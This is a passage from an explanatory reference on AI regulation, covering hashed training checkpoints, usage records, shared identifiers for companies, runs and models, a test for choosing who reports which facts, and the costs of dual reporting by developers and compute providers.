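A developer can file a hash of its records during training and reveal the records later, which makes it much harder to rewrite them. *SciCheck* (2026) uses this idea to check scientific work. A researcher saves the model at regular intervals and publishes a hash of the saved copies. A checker then repeats randomly chosen segments of the run and compares the results. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, checking 60 would reveal at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Repeating even a short segment of a leading model's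 training would take many chips and access to the developer's data, so a regulator would rarely do it. But filing the hash takes almost no effort, and records that didn't match it would be evidence of tampering.

Usage records for commercial AI services already exist. *Beyond Training* found that all four vendors it examined count the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads or writes) in each request, mainly for billing. After an incident, a regulator could ask for one customer's totals without reading any conversations.

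Keeping records and handing them over only on request costs little beyond storage and gives the regulator no information about most customers. The main weakness is that the regulator needs a name to ask about, so this approach works best after a complaint, an incident report or a failed match between the two sides' reports.

### Shared identifiers

A regulator comparing thousands of reports would need them to use the same numbers for companies, runs and models.

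- **Companies.** Egan and Heim suggest a tax number or its equivalent. The financial industry also has the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that works across borders. Either would show that "Acme AI Ltd" and "Acme Artificial Intelligence" are the same company, but not who secretly controls it.
- **Runs.** The regulator could issue a number when the developer gives notice, and the provider could add it to its own report. The saved copies in the SciCheck method could tie that number to the training that took place.
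- **Models.** A hash of the weights identifies an exact copy. But someone who quantizes the model, or changes a single weight, gets a different hash, so each new model would also need its parent's identifier.

Linked identifiers would also make a leak more damaging, because a thief could use them to reconstruct a developer's research programme. The regulator could reduce this risk by separately storing the list that connects run numbers to company names.

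### A test for choosing who reports

The following test is this reference's own synthesis. It asks five questions about each fact a regulator wants:

1. Who already records it for their own purposes?
2. Can that party name the producer?
3. Who would gain from misreporting it?
4. How many parties would have to report?
5. How much privacy would people or companies lose?

The answers to the first two questions suggest who should report. If that party would gain from a false report, the regulator needs a second source. If very many parties would report, or the information is very private, the records should stay closed until someone asks for them.

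| Fact | Who already records it | Can they name the producer? | Who gains from a false report? | Number of reporters | Privacy lost | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Compute providers and resellers | Only if resellers pass names on | Resellers afraid of losing sales | Few, above a size limit | Owners' personal details | Pass-through |
| Size of run | Developer; the provider has chip-hours | Yes, though the provider may know only the reseller | Developers near a threshold | Few | Dates and scale of training | Matching |
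| Capability results | Developer | Yes | Developer | Few | Trade secrets | Developer's report and outside audit |
| Energy | Data-centre operator for the site; developer for each model | The operator knows tenants, not models | Either, to look more efficient | Thousands of sites | Clues about tenants' activity | Matching |
| Model parentage | Uploader; the host can compare files | Often only by account name | Uploaders who broke a licence | Few hosts, many uploaders | Little | Fallback |
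| Use | Deployer; the service running the model | Usually knows its supplier | Deployer | Very many | Users' requests | Records on request |
| Incidents | Developer and victim, in their logs | The developer can; the victim often can't | Both, if they fear lawsuits | Few developers, any victim | Conversations in logs | Developer's report and forwarded complaints |

Capability results are the only row with no intermediary, so an outside auditor has to supply the second opinion.

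### Which reports would find the start-up

The invented start-up rented 2,000 chips for a month, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, it paid $3.6 million, about 7 per cent of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. Egan and Heim's scheme would therefore probably not cover it. A pass-through duty with a lower threshold would give the regulator the start-up's legal name, whereas if the compute provider reported only its direct customer, the regulator would get the reseller's name.

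The start-up's own work would be too small for a matching scheme that began at 10^25 operations, and nobody would report its test results. An energy report would name the building's operator, and a statement of each tenant's share might name the compute provider, but neither would name the start-up.

The model host's records might show only the start-up's account name. If the insurer had downloaded a repackaged copy, the insurer's records would show the repackager's name, and the regulator would need the host's comparison of files to trace the copy to the start-up. The social network's records and the mark on the picture would lead only to the policyholder and the insurer's app.

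The regulator could find the legal name behind the account by matching the account's email address with the reseller's customer records. If the start-up had listed its company identifier on the model's page, the regulator would not need the reseller.

### The case against asking twice

Two reports cost more than one, and the cost is heaviest for small firms. If a filing cost every company $500,000 a year, it would take 5 per cent of revenue from a company earning $10 million and 0.005 per cent from one earning $10 billion. Heim and colleagues reply that their rules would cover only customers running workloads worth tens of millions of dollars or more, and that providers already hold most of the data. That answer works only if the threshold stays high. It wouldn't help a small reseller with a pass-through duty, which is a good reason to require names only for large rentals.

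Large developers that own their data centres would also gain an advantage. A developer that rents its chips would have to reveal its training schedule through its supplier, while Google could report on itself. The remedy is to keep the supplier check for everyone else and give companies that supply their own chips a different second check, such as inspections or an outside auditor.

Dual reporting could also blur responsibility. A developer might argue that its provider had approved the run, and the provider might argue that it had relied on the developer's declaration. The law can limit this by making each party responsible only for facts in its own records. The provider would be liable for a false chip count, but not for a dangerous model it could not test. Separate reports would also give a court better evidence than a single joint filing.

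If both parties report only above the same compute threshold, neither would report a dangerous model trained below it, for example with only 10^24 operations. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the 2024 US proposal for relying on such thresholds. Heim and colleagues suggest adding other triggers, such as the type of training data, the number of users, or a system's ability to act with little supervision. A compute provider can observe very little of this, so the duty to report it would fall mainly on developers and deployers.
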